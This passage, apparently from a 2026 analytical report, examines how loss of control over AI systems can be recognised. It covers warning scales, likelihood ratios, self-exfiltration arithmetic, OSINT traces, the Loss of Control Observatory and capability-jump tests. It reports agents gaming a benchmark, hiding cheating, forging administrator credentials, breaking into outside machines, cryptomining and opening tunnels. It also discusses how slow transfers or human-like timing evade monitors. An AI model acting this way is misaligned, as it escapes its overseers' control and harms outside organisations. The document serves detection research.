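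Finally, the sign should be hard for the AI system to fake or hide. Deception in laboratory tests is a weak sign by this standard. OpenAI and Apollo Research found in 2025 that models acted covertly less often when they realized they were being tested, so a good result may mean only that the model recognized the test. An administrator account is harder to hide because it has to exist on the server to work, but agents can sometimes do without one. On July 19, agents found a signing key left over from the earlier activity and used it to forge an administrator's pass. They could forge another whenever they needed it, so they did not have to keep an account. A monitor should therefore look for unexplained administrator actions as well as accounts.

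### How much a sign is worth

The likelihood ratio expresses a sign's diagnosticity as a number:

likelihood ratio = P(sign if event) / P(sign if no event).

To use it, analysts write the probability of an event as odds, so that 1 in 1,000 becomes 1:999, and then multiply:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The figures below are invented. They assume that 1 test run in 1,000 turns into an escape.

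| Sign | Seen in escapes | Seen in ordinary runs | Likelihood ratio | Probability of an escape after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has deceived people in laboratory tests | 90% | 30% | 3 | 0.3% |
| Connection to an unknown outside address | 60% | 3% | 20 | 2% |
| Unexplained administrator account | 50% | 0.5% | 100 | 9% |

Deception occurs in more of the escapes than the account does, but it is a much worse warning sign because it is also common when no escape happens. In the earlier example, pausing a run was worthwhile above a probability of 0.5%, a threshold that the account would easily pass but deception alone would not.

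With these numbers, the odds of an escape fall to about one-seventh if the model has never deceived anyone in tests (10% / 70%), but only to about half if there is no unexplained account (50% / 99.5%). The absence of deception is much less reassuring if the model can tell when it is being tested.

Two signs multiply if they are independent, meaning that seeing one does not make the other more likely, either among escapes or among ordinary runs. If the account and the outside connection are independent, together they turn odds of 1:999 into

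1 × 100 × 20 : 999 = 2,000 : 999,

a probability of about 67%.

Now suppose that most unexplained accounts in ordinary runs come from engineers who did maintenance and forgot to record it, and that this maintenance often involves an outside connection. An outside connection might then appear in 30% of ordinary runs with an unexplained account, instead of the usual 3%. If it still appears in 60% of escapes, its likelihood ratio given the account is 60% / 30% = 2. The odds become 200:999, a probability of about 17%. An analyst who overlooked the link and multiplied by 20 would report 67%.

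Laboratory deception has another weakness as an alarm, because it is evidence of a model's tendencies rather than its current actions. A model that deceived testers in March has the same test result on the day it escapes as on every other day since. The result is a good reason to watch the model more closely, but it cannot show that the model's behavior has changed.

Deception during real work is rarer and more closely tied to a specific moment, but it still produces many alarms. It affected less than 1% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents, according to *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*. If the rate were one run in 1,000, ten million runs would contain 10,000 cases.

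### The July intrusion on the scale

Several of the seven indicators appeared in July. Agents used other people's credentials and gave themselves administrator rights. This is unauthorized resource acquisition, the indicator that had no labeled case in February. Agents also coordinated with other AI systems on the message board to escape controls, which the definition of manipulation includes. Cheating on ExploitGym fits goal misgeneralization, which covers reaching a stated objective by unintended means. It is less clear whether the agents' behavior counts as deception, because the definition concerns false beliefs in humans and the agents mainly tried to fool automated graders. OpenAI does not describe any attempt by the agents to avoid being shut down.

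Three indicators in one case meet a criterion for Level 4. The agents also tried to conceal their cheating, did measurable harm to Hugging Face, and got around the network controls meant to contain them. On a literal reading, the second criterion for Level 5 could even put the case at that level, because the agents went from OpenAI's file server to a program run by a Modal customer, and from there to several groups of Hugging Face's machines. But the case clearly did not meet the first Level 5 criterion, since cutting off network access worked.

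OpenAI describes the intrusion as the most severe activity of this kind that it has identified from its models. But if meeting any one criterion is enough to qualify for a level, the scale puts the intrusion at the same level as the deleted database, unless a reader accepts the argument for Level 5.

There is also a case for Level 1, because the agents were taking a controlled evaluation. OpenAI stresses that the test did not reflect its production environments. The models ran without the standing instructions and review systems that customers' versions have, and the main model was never meant for release. Yet OpenAI also describes the Hugging Face machines that the agents broke into as "production infrastructure". The institute's framework does not define "production".

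Whether the July tests should count as production depends on the purpose of the scale. If the aim is to judge how dangerous AI products are, leaving out the tests is reasonable. OpenAI later built an evaluation of how readily models compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that they could be more than 100 times less likely to do so with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. The intrusion is therefore weak evidence about what customers' agents would do. But if the aim is to recognize a system that is out of control, where its actions have effects matters more than whether it has been released. Hugging Face's credentials would have been no more exposed if a released model had taken them.

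OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment. The scale would work better with these three stages than with the single word "production", especially if it also recorded whether anyone outside the developer was affected.

The definition also affects how the scale would treat other incidents. In September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. Kanchwala writes in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that the incidents involved unreleased models in training and evaluation, and included hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online. Together with the July intrusion and the UK test, they look like the consistent pattern that Level 3 describes.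 But if evaluations do not count as production, the criteria that count incidents cannot raise the level above 2, however many such cases companies report.

### An event in progress or the general level of risk

The next table applies the scale to what people knew on four dates.

| Date | What people knew | Level if evaluations count only as Level 1 | Level if any one criterion is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
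| June 27 | OpenAI's on-call staff: agents share a message board and use the file server to reach other parts of the network | 1 | 3 |
| July 5 | OpenAI's incident responders: the file server has an unauthorized administrator account | 1 | 3, arguably 4 |
| July 16 | The public: an AI agent with an unknown operator has attacked Hugging Face | No change, because it looked like an ordinary attack | No change |
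| July 21 | The public: the agents were OpenAI's and were taking a test | 1 | At least 4 |

Under the strict reading, the level never rises. Under the loose one, OpenAI's staff would have reached Level 3 on June 27, two weeks before the agents took confidential data from Hugging Face. But the experiment in which Claude 3 Opus overwrote its instructions would also count as Level 3 under the loose reading. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found indicators of scheming and self-preservation in that experiment, although it took place in a controlled setting. A company that stopped work at every Level 3 would therefore have to stop a good deal of safety research.

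Outsiders would have had no usable reading until eight days after the attack ended. Information from other tests also arrived late. AISI stopped its runs on July 28 but did not tell OpenAI until August 3 that one of the company's models had gone beyond the scope of the test.

The scale is therefore better suited to tracking the general level of risk than to flagging an event in progress. This largely matches how its authors describe it, since they define indicators as signs of progress toward an event and expect loss of control to emerge gradually. They also warn that by Level 4 the systems involved may already be in wide use, and that AI systems can act faster than people respond.

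### Arguments over a shared scale

The case for a common scale rests mainly on the needs of people who are not AI specialists. In the institute's Q&A, Verma argues that policymakers need to know what to ask and when to step in, even if they don't understand the technical details. Tkeshelashvili worries that control could slip away too gradually for anyone to notice. If companies treat each odd behavior as a separate glitch, nobody sees them adding up. Agreed levels would also let companies and governments settle their responses in advance, as the United Kingdom's terrorism threat levels help security staff decide how much protection to put in place. Tkeshelashvili adds that foresight is especially valuable when the consequences of waiting for harm would be too severe.

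These are good reasons to have a scale, but this one combines two different kinds. The UK threat levels describe the general danger to a country, while the US government's Cyber Incident Severity Schema, also cited as a model, grades single incidents. The proposed scale uses both "widespread production incidents", which describes the state of the world, and three indicators in a single case, which describes one incident, so one deleted database can appear to move the whole world to Level 4. Two separate scales would remove much of this difficulty.

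The indicators also overlap. The definition of self-preserving behavior includes concealing errors, that of deception includes leaving out key information, and that of scheming includes inventing explanations after the fact. A single cover-up can match all three, as it did in the database case. Counting it as three separate signs repeats the mistake of the analyst who multiplied correlated likelihood ratios.

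The level also depends on what companies disclose. A developer that searches its old records and publishes what it finds can push the level up even while its systems are becoming safer. The framework has no rule for lowering the level, and people may stop paying attention to a warning that only rises. The framework leaves specific responses to later publications, so Level 3 does not oblige anyone to act.

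### OpenAI's planned triggers

The severity triggers that OpenAI announced in August will specify a response for each degree of severity, which the institute's levels do not. They will cover attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorized coordination between agents, and bypassing another organization's security controls. Staff can observe each of these in a single run, whether or not the model has been released. Agents had done the first two by late May, more than six weeks before they took data from Hugging Face. A response triggered only by the third may come too late to protect the other organization.

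OpenAI plans to set thresholds for when to contain a problem in a training run immediately, correct it while training continues, or correct it before the next run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The burden of proof would then be on those who want to continue, as it is under the company's 30-minute rule.

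Some triggers do not need a person to judge severity. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes safeguards that OpenAI announced on November 18. Models train without internet access, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the instruction. The automatic stop probably matters more for recognition. On July 19, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the start of the shutdown, and a faster off switch would not have shortened that delay.

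The main weakness of company triggers is that each company grades its own incidents. OpenAI tested new safeguards by replaying cases from internal use in which a model had misbehaved, and it rated every action the safeguards missed as "low-severity". In one, a model noticed that a resource was missing and began logging in to other machines without a good reason. It also tried to enter other employees' machines. On the institute's list, this would probably count as unauthorized resource acquisition. OpenAI's rating may be fair, since the attempt failed and stayed inside the company. But agents were also trying to reach other machines on OpenAI's network on June 27, when on-call staff decided that the run could continue. If companies graded such attempts on a shared scale, outsiders could at least check whether different companies rated similar attempts the same way.

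## Signs visible from outside: self-copying, resource use and public reports

Company triggers and warning scales depend on records that few people outside the developer can see. If an AI system has copied itself to computers elsewhere, or if its developer has noticed nothing wrong, other people would have to recognize the event from its effects on networks, bills and users.

### What a copy would leave behind

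Self-exfiltration begins with a large transfer of data out of the developer's network. A byte has eight bits, so

transfer time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes / link speed in bits per second.

A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, has one terabyte of weights. At 100 megabits a second, the transfer takes

8 × 1,000,000,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 80,000 seconds,

or about 22 hours. That would give a security team most of a day to notice. But data centers often have much faster links, and many capable models are smaller.

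| Weights | 100 megabits a second | 1 gigabit a second | 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte (500 billion parameters) | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 54 gigabytes (27 billion parameters) | 72 minutes | 7 minutes | 43 seconds |

OpenAI's new rule allows up to an hour between a serious flag and a pause. In an hour, less than half of the terabyte could be sent out at 1 gigabit per second, but all of it could be sent at 10 gigabits per second.

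A system could also send the weights out slowly. Sending a terabyte over 30 days takes only about 3 megabits a second, roughly as much as one video stream. An alarm for sudden bursts of traffic would miss this. A running total of all data leaving the machines that hold the weights would eventually reveal it, because the total is the same at any speed.

Once the weights arrive, the copy needs computers powerful enough to run them. A cybersecurity director interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues said a frontier model needs at least 8 to 16 GPUs, the specialized chips that run AI models, and that some designs need 72 or more. Somebody has to rent or steal that hardware. Renting leaves an account and payments, while stealing leaves the owner with unexplained usage and perhaps a larger bill.

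An agent that rents access to a commercial model doesn't need its own GPUs and leaves less evidence. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active one would cost around $75 a day, which many small software firms could spend without anyone noticing. Cryptocurrency payments are public, but one of their interviewees warned that analysts tend to overestimate how much they can learn about a particular agent from these records.

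### No confirmed case so far

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an AI system copying its own weights out of its developer's control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came close in some respects, since they worked from hijacked machines outside OpenAI. But their reasoning still ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the test.

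According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the research group Palisade placed several models in a controlled network and instructed them to find vulnerable computers and copy themselves there, and some succeeded. The website Live in the Future reports success rates of 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 33% for both GPT-5.4 and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose weights anyone can download. Only the Qwen model copied itself, because Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights and installed a Qwen model instead.

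Each successful copy took about 50 minutes. If every copy made another at the same pace, one copy would become 64 in five hours. That assumes an endless supply of poorly defended computers with enough power, which no real network offers. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared many such test environments to "soft jelly" and told reporters that the results might look far less alarming in a company with even moderate monitoring. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model would copy itself without instructions.

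Some incidents in ordinary use resemble self-copying but are much easier to stop. In one, an agent named JARVIS, without asking its user, set up a second agent, VISION, to share its workload. In another, a Gemini agent that was allowed only to plan started a separate agent that could make changes. Neither report describes model weights leaving the provider's computers, so the provider could presumably have cut off both agents.

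### ROME and the firewall alerts

The clearest published case of resource use exposing an AI system comes from a team at the Chinese company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how the team built ROME, an agent for programming and other multi-step tasks. Most of the paper is about training methods, and the incident takes up a few paragraphs in a section on safety data.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by performing calculations. The team at first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as badly configured controls on outgoing traffic or a break-in from outside.

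This first guess was sensible, because criminals often hijack cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency and few people at the time would have expected a model in training to do it. But the violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in time. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the model was using tools and running code. The logs recorded the model starting the steps that led to the traffic.

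Repeated alerts made this comparison much more informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the relevant episodes took up 5% of the training time. An alert caused by an unrelated intruder would have a 1 in 20 chance of falling within one of them, and four independent alerts would have a 1 in 160,000 chance of all doing so. A single alert could not have ruled out coincidence, and a team that stopped investigating after correcting its firewall settings might never have made the comparison.

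The agent had diverted GPUs from training to cryptocurrency mining and opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. Neither action was requested in its tasks or needed to complete them. In a reverse SSH tunnel, a machine inside a network opens a connection to the outside, which someone there can then use to send commands back in. Firewalls that mainly block incoming connections do not stop it.

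The team interprets both as side effects of reinforcement learning rather than something a prompt suggested. The passage describes the logs without reproducing them, so outsiders cannot easily check for other explanations, such as a hidden mining program in software the agent installed. It also gives no dates, so nobody can calculate the recognition lag. SC Media dates the alerts to March 3–7, which is hard to reconcile with a paper first posted the previous December.

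In July 2026, OpenAI similarly took its agents' activity at first to be primarily a security problem. Alibaba's team was able to correct its first guess because it had both the firewall's records and the model's. A company at the other end of the tunnel or the operator of the mining service would have seen only what looked like an ordinary connection or customer.

### Where outsiders could look

Bollinger and colleagues asked how much people without such access could detect. They work with open-source intelligence, the collection and analysis of publicly available information. Investigators already use it to follow weapons programs and document war crimes.

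Their study starts from two threat models, or descriptions of what an analyst might be looking for. One is a power-seeking agent that escapes its developer and gathers computing power, money and other resources. The other is institutional compromise, in which an organization gives an agent legitimate access to important systems and the agent goes beyond what anyone intended. In their hypothetical example, an AI managing military supplies gradually reroutes them based on its own assessment of threats, and commanders discover the shortages only in combat.

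A power-seeking agent must obtain resources from outside, so it should leave more external traces. Institutional compromise requires no break-in and may leave only odd patterns in purchasing records. The study nevertheless gives it priority in the near term, because current systems can already do everything it requires. In December 2025, an Amazon coding agent was given a routine repair and deleted and rebuilt a live environment, causing a 13-hour outage.

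Bollinger and colleagues used the literature and 14 interviews to list 12 observable traces. They rated how feasible and how valuable it would be to monitor each one.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in which users show an AI system disobeying or manipulating | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or skilled than the goal requires | High | High |
| Network traffic to the providers of frontier models | Medium | High |
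| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is really doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections or copies | Low | High |
| Purchasing, budget and regulatory records | High | Medium |
| Public code and leaked access keys | High | Medium |
| AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Weak security at companies that sell AI agents | Medium | Medium |
| Habits in how agents set up websites and servers | Medium | Medium |
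| Odd decisions, such as carrying out a whole attack alone | Medium | Medium |
| Nonstop or inhumanly fast activity | Medium | Low |

These ratings are untested judgments. The "unexpected connections or copies" row, which is the closest to self-exfiltration, has the lowest feasibility rating. Bollinger and colleagues would raise that rating to high if regulators gave monitors access to data that companies now keep private.

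### Why experts trusted output more than timing

All three experts whom the researchers consulted on behavior doubted that timing would give away a rogue AI system, even though software can work all night without a break. One pointed out that human attackers already randomize the timing of their programs to avoid detection. Another expected a rogue system to limit its activity to office hours. The third thought that an agent with plenty of time might work at an ordinary pace without any intention to deceive.

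The experts put more trust in what a system produces. Human attackers usually do the minimum because extra effort is a burden. Someone hiding malicious code might disguise one function and rename a few variables, while an AI system might disguise the entire program. They also suggested looking for great skill applied to a trivial target. A missing trail could be another clue, because people often buy stolen passwords on criminal markets, while an AI system could carry out every stage of an attack itself.

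The July attack on Hugging Face partly supports this view. The agents used considerable skill to get the answers to a test, a clear mismatch between ability and goal. But Hugging Face did not know their goal, and it recognized an AI agent partly by its pace, the feature the experts trusted least. Pace was useful because the agents had apparently made no effort to look human.

Excessive thoroughness may also become less informative as criminals use AI agents. It can distinguish an AI system from a person working by hand, but not an uncontrolled system from one following a criminal's instructions. One interviewee, a software engineer, considered it "futile" to look for technical differences between agents and people, and recommended watching for harmful activity whoever is behind it. A security engineer was similarly doubtful about software that flags anything unusual. After years of attempts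 in the field, he said, "we never really succeeded at that".

### Traffic to the providers of frontier models

The cybersecurity director instead favored monitoring traffic to the addresses of the few cloud providers that run most frontier models, calling this "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". An agent that depends on one of these models can keep its files and tools on any computer, but it must send a request to the provider for every step of its reasoning.

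The appeal is that an agent cannot avoid this traffic by behaving more like a person. It cannot reason without sending the requests.

Network traffic to a model provider is much better evidence that an agent exists than that it is out of control, because millions of legitimate programs send the same kind of request. The contents are encrypted, so someone watching the network sees mainly the destination, volume and timing, and only unusual volume or timing stands out. The provider can read the requests, but it is not an outside observer.

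The method also has two large gaps. First, it would probably have revealed nothing in July, because OpenAI's agents were reasoning on OpenAI's own computers. Second, a system that had copied its own weights would run them itself without a provider, so the GPUs it used would be a better trace than its traffic.

An agent that runs entirely on local machines leaves almost no trace that outsiders can see until it reaches someone else's machine. Several interviewees were not very worried about such agents, because models small enough for consumer hardware reasoned poorly. But in the month the study came out, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available local models could power a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another, and that the worm could change its strategy as it spread. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*,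 consider this more worrying than OpenAI's escape.

Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that open sources alone cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because the most revealing records belong to companies. Analysts can still use them to find anomalies, track trends and help make the case for access to private data. In December, Verma (2026) complained in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies had moved quickly to lock their systems down after the summer's incidents, but the ability to detect loss of control had not kept pace.

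### The Loss of Control Observatory

Of the 12 traces, only users' transcripts are already monitored on a large scale. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. The observatory looks for scheming and related behavior, such as ignoring a direct instruction. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) explains how it works.

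The Observatory searches the social network X for posts that mention AI, contain a word suggesting deception or alarm, and include either an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model discards posts that are clearly irrelevant. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the rest, including any text in screenshots, and scores the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 or more counts as credible. Software and people then merge posts about the same incident.

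| Stage, October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts that match the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that pass the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that score 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

The model gave 516 of the 698 incidents a 5, the lowest qualifying score, which allows for partial evidence, minor behavior or some doubt about credibility. It gave one incident an 8 and none a 9. In the incident that scored 8, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him by name.

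Many of the other incidents would be familiar to anyone who has used a coding agent. One agent deleted hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. Another lost access to a chat service and took over a different agent's account to keep posting. The researchers found no catastrophic cases and described most of the harm as limited or easy to reverse.

### How it filters out hoaxes

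Anyone can fake a screenshot. A shared chat link is much harder to fake because it opens the AI company's own copy of the conversation, but such links usually do not cover agents working on a user's computer. The Observatory therefore accepts both and relies on instructions to the scoring model to account for possible fakes.

Under these instructions, the model marks down posts that are jokes, advertisements or scams, where faked transcripts are more likely, and claims that lack context or that the user may have misunderstood. If a case could be either scheming or a simple error, the model must treat it as an error. If two scores seem plausible, it must choose the lower one. It also labels experiments so that the researchers can exclude them.

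To test the scoring, two people rated 52 posts, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of nine models. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, the two people scored 0.70 with each other, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against their combined rating.

The model therefore reads posts about as well as an expert does, but a good fake can fool an expert too. The test also used only 52 posts, too few to measure a low error rate that could still let many unfounded reports through. If the model wrongly accepted just 0.1% of the 183,420 posts it read, about 183 of the 895 it judged credible would be unfounded, or about a fifth. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that some reports may be false and suggest contacting the people who posted them when more certainty is needed.

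### More misbehavior or more users

The Observatory counted 65 credible incidents in its first month and 319 in its last, a 4.9-fold increase. To check whether people were simply talking more about AI, the researchers also tracked posts that passed the first screening, which rose 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with any negative reaction, which rose 1.3-fold. The number of credible incidents per post that passed the first screening therefore rose about 2.9-fold.

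This makes growing chatter an unlikely explanation for the whole increase, but several others remain. The number of reported incidents is roughly

uses of AI agents × incidents per use × share of incidents that users post.

The comparison with other posts is a rough check on the last factor but does little to separate the first two. New agents and more capable models came out throughout those five months, and a person who switches from a chatbot to an agent gives the AI system far more opportunities to delete something. If the use of agents tripled while users' posting habits stayed the same, incidents per use rose about 1.6-fold. If use grew fivefold, incidents per use did not rise. Shaffer Shane and colleagues do not know the number of uses and do not claim that models became more inclined to scheme. AI companies could supply much of the missing usage data.

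Someone who wants to know whether models are getting worse needs the number of incidents per use, because the total grows with the number of users even if the models do not change. People who have to respond to incidents still need the total.

Unless the counting method changed, the rise in incidents in July 2026 looks more like a return to the level of early spring than a move beyond it. The Observatory recorded 306 incidents that month, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 for the year so far, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The Guardian described July as a new high, in a story excerpted in AInauten's *Sharp rise in incidents of AI escaping users’ control, research finds*. But 306 incidents in 31 days is about ten a day, the same rate as in the 32 days to March 12. If the yearly total runs to the end of July, January to May averaged 240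 incidents a month, so June was unusually quiet.

Publicity may also have contributed. OpenAI's announcement of July 21 gave users a reason to post about misbehavior they might otherwise have ignored. Daily counts from before and after that date would help show how much this mattered. The OECD's incident monitor, which classifies news stories automatically, also created an entry for news of the increase itself, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

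### What public reports can and cannot reach

The Observatory finds many cases that older collections miss. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents of every kind from May through July. The Observatory logged 464 incidents of the narrower kind it tracks in June and July. Small failures in software work rarely make the news, but programmers complain about them online.

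The Observatory has much less access to what happens inside AI companies. Company tests involve no customers who could post screenshots, and the Observatory deliberately excludes experiments, so its method did not cover the most serious events of the summer. In September, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes and that the problem was "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known" (quoted by Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). The Observatory has called on companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents themselves, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026).

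Speed is another limitation. Shaffer Shane and colleagues hope that public posts could alert emergency responders within minutes. A post can appear that quickly, but a user has to notice the problem first, and a user who is successfully deceived by an agent won't post about it. The July totals came out on August 28. Monthly totals can show a trend, but an emergency service would need continuous monitoring and somebody on duty to check each serious report.

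Public reports may matter most for agents that run on local models, because no AI company has records of what those agents do. Bollinger and colleagues note that a report from someone who encounters such an agent may be the only outside evidence that anything happened. Matias and Zhang argue for incident reporting that does not depend on the large developers. But a search of X for posts about AI would have missed the student's warning in the UK test, because the student posted it on GitHub and described the code as malware.

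## Telling a capability jump from noise: Claude Mythos Preview

Users may see nothing to report when a model's capabilities jump, so people have to find the jump by testing models and comparing the results with the earlier trend. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, 2026, shows how long that can take even when the developer immediately calls the change a leap.

### What people knew, and when

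*Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of Anthropic's documentation, says the company's staff had been using an early version of the model since February 24. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported "a striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks". The company was most worried about hacking. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* says the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

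Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave selected organizations access and up to $100 million in usage credits through a program called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff | An early version was in use inside the company |
| April 7 | The public | Anthropic considered the model's hacking ability a leap and was restricting access |
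| April 7 onward | Project Glasswing's members | What a stronger version could do with their own software |
| Later in April | AISI | The model was the first to complete its simulated attack on a small company network |
| June 11 | The public | An outside estimate put the model about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws |

The public thus heard of the model 42 days after Anthropic's staff began using it, and the outside estimate came after 107 days. AISI's tests provided an independent check in between. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as "a step up over previous frontier models", at a time when cyber abilities were already improving quickly.

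### How Epoch AI measured the jump

The June estimate comes from *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI looked separately at two abilities an attacker needs: finding a flaw in software and writing an exploit that takes advantage of it.

For exploits, the researchers gathered about 15 cybersecurity tests and combined the scores into one index. An index of this kind gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty, and chooses the values that best explain all the scores. Roughly,

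expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (ability − difficulty))),

where *a* measures how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. This allows researchers to compare models that did not all take the same tests.

Epoch AI then plotted the index against time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

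Some people had argued that the two models were about equally good at hacking. Epoch AI found two reasons for the disagreement. First, testers had run some of the comparisons on an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Second, both models scored near the maximum on several of the older tests, where a gap in ability has little effect on scores. In the formula with *a* = 1, a model whose ability is 3 points above a test's difficulty scores 95%, and one 5 points above scores 99%. On a harder test, the same two-point gap could produce scores of 50% and 88%.

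Newer tests such as ExploitGym, the one OpenAI's agents were taking in July, showed the difference again. But the maximum possible score on ExploitGym was uncertain. Its creators estimated that 60% to 70% of its 898 tasks were solvable, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. OpenAI later found that models had solved 78% of the tasks at least once, so 65% was probably too low. That should not change the conclusion much, since Epoch AI got similar results with any maximum of 50% or more.

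The evidence on finding flaws was more dramatic but weaker. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing had also paid for a lot of searching. If organizations searched 3.6 times as hard in May, that could explain the rise without a better model. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools.

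Epoch AI concluded that Claude Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits, but that its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that even the overall advance was not a break in the trend, given the model's larger size and the time that had passed, but he considered the renewed ability to build larger models "effectively a trend break". The disagreement is mostly about causes, and someone defending a network needs to know how capable the attacker has become regardless of whether the cause is a larger model or a better method.

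### Testing for a break in a trend

A single high score can be luck, so analysts need a rule for deciding when a departure from the trend is real. One method starts with the earlier models:

1. Fit a line to their scores, so that expected score = *a* + *b* × months.
2. Calculate the standard deviation *s* of their distances from the line.
3. For each new model, calculate *z* = (actual score − expected score) / *s*.

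Analysts should leave the new model out when they fit the trend line, because a very high score would pull the line up and make the jump look smaller.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores rise by one point a month and that *s* is 2.5 points. A model 7 points above the line is seven months ahead of the trend and has *z* = 7/2.5 = 2.8. If the distances follow a normal distribution, a model will score that high by chance about one time in 390. But companies release many models and test each on many abilities, so somebody will see a 1-in-390 result fairly often. *s* is also uncertain because it is estimated from only a handful of earlier models.

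The cumulative-sum rule, which comes from factory quality control, adds up the evidence from successive models:

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + *z* − *k*), with an alarm when *S* rises above *h*.

The allowance *k* keeps small deviations from piling up. The zero prevents a run of weak models from building up a deficit that would mask a later jump. With *k* = 0.5, *h* = 4 and two successive models at *z* = 2.8,

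- after the first model, *S* = 0 + 2.8 − 0.5 = 2.3, so there is no alarm;
- after the second, *S* = 2.3 + 2.8 − 0.5 = 4.6, which sets off the alarm.

If the second model had been exactly on trend, *S* would have fallen to 1.8, and a few more ordinary models would have brought it back to zero.

A lower *h* gives earlier warning but more false alarms. The averages below are approximate and assume that the models' deviations are independent and normally distributed.

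| *h* | Models per false alarm when nothing has changed | Models needed to detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation | Alarm in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 4 | First model |
| 3 | 120 | 6 | Second model |
| 4 | 340 | 8 | Second model |
| 5 | 930 | 10 | Third model, if it also has *z* = 2.8 |

If ten important models come out each year, *h* = 2 produces a false alarm about every four years, and *h* = 4 about every 34 years. The choice of *h* depends on how people respond to an alarm, as it did with the missile alerts. If an alarm only leads testers to repeat their tests and review a model's permissions, detecting a jump one model sooner is worth a false alarm every four years. If an alarm stops a company from releasing anything, a higher *h* makes more sense.

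The cumulative sum is best at detecting a modest, lasting rise and is less suited to a sudden jump. A rule that raises an alarm for any single model above *z* = 2.7 would give a false alarm about once in 290 models, nearly the same rate as the cumulative sum with *h* = 4. The single-model rule would have caught the jump in the example at the first model, but it would need about 22 models to detect the lasting rise of one standard deviation that the cumulative sum detects in eight. Analysts can run both rules together, though this produces somewhat more false alarms.

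Epoch AI did not use either rule, but its figures allow a rough test. A 90% interval normally extends 1.645 standard errors to each side. The lower half of the interval for Mythos Preview therefore implies a standard error of about (7 − 3)/1.645 = 2.4 months, which puts the model about 2.9 standard errors above the trend. The same calculation puts GPT-5.5 about 2.5 standard errors above it. Applying the rule to the two models, in either order, brings *S* to about 4.4, just enough for an alarm at *h* = 4.

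This trial favors the rule. Standard errors measure uncertainty about the estimate, not how far models usually fall from the line, and both estimates rely on the same line and many of the same tests. Some of the tests also did not exist in April, so nobody could have made this calculation when Anthropic announced the model.

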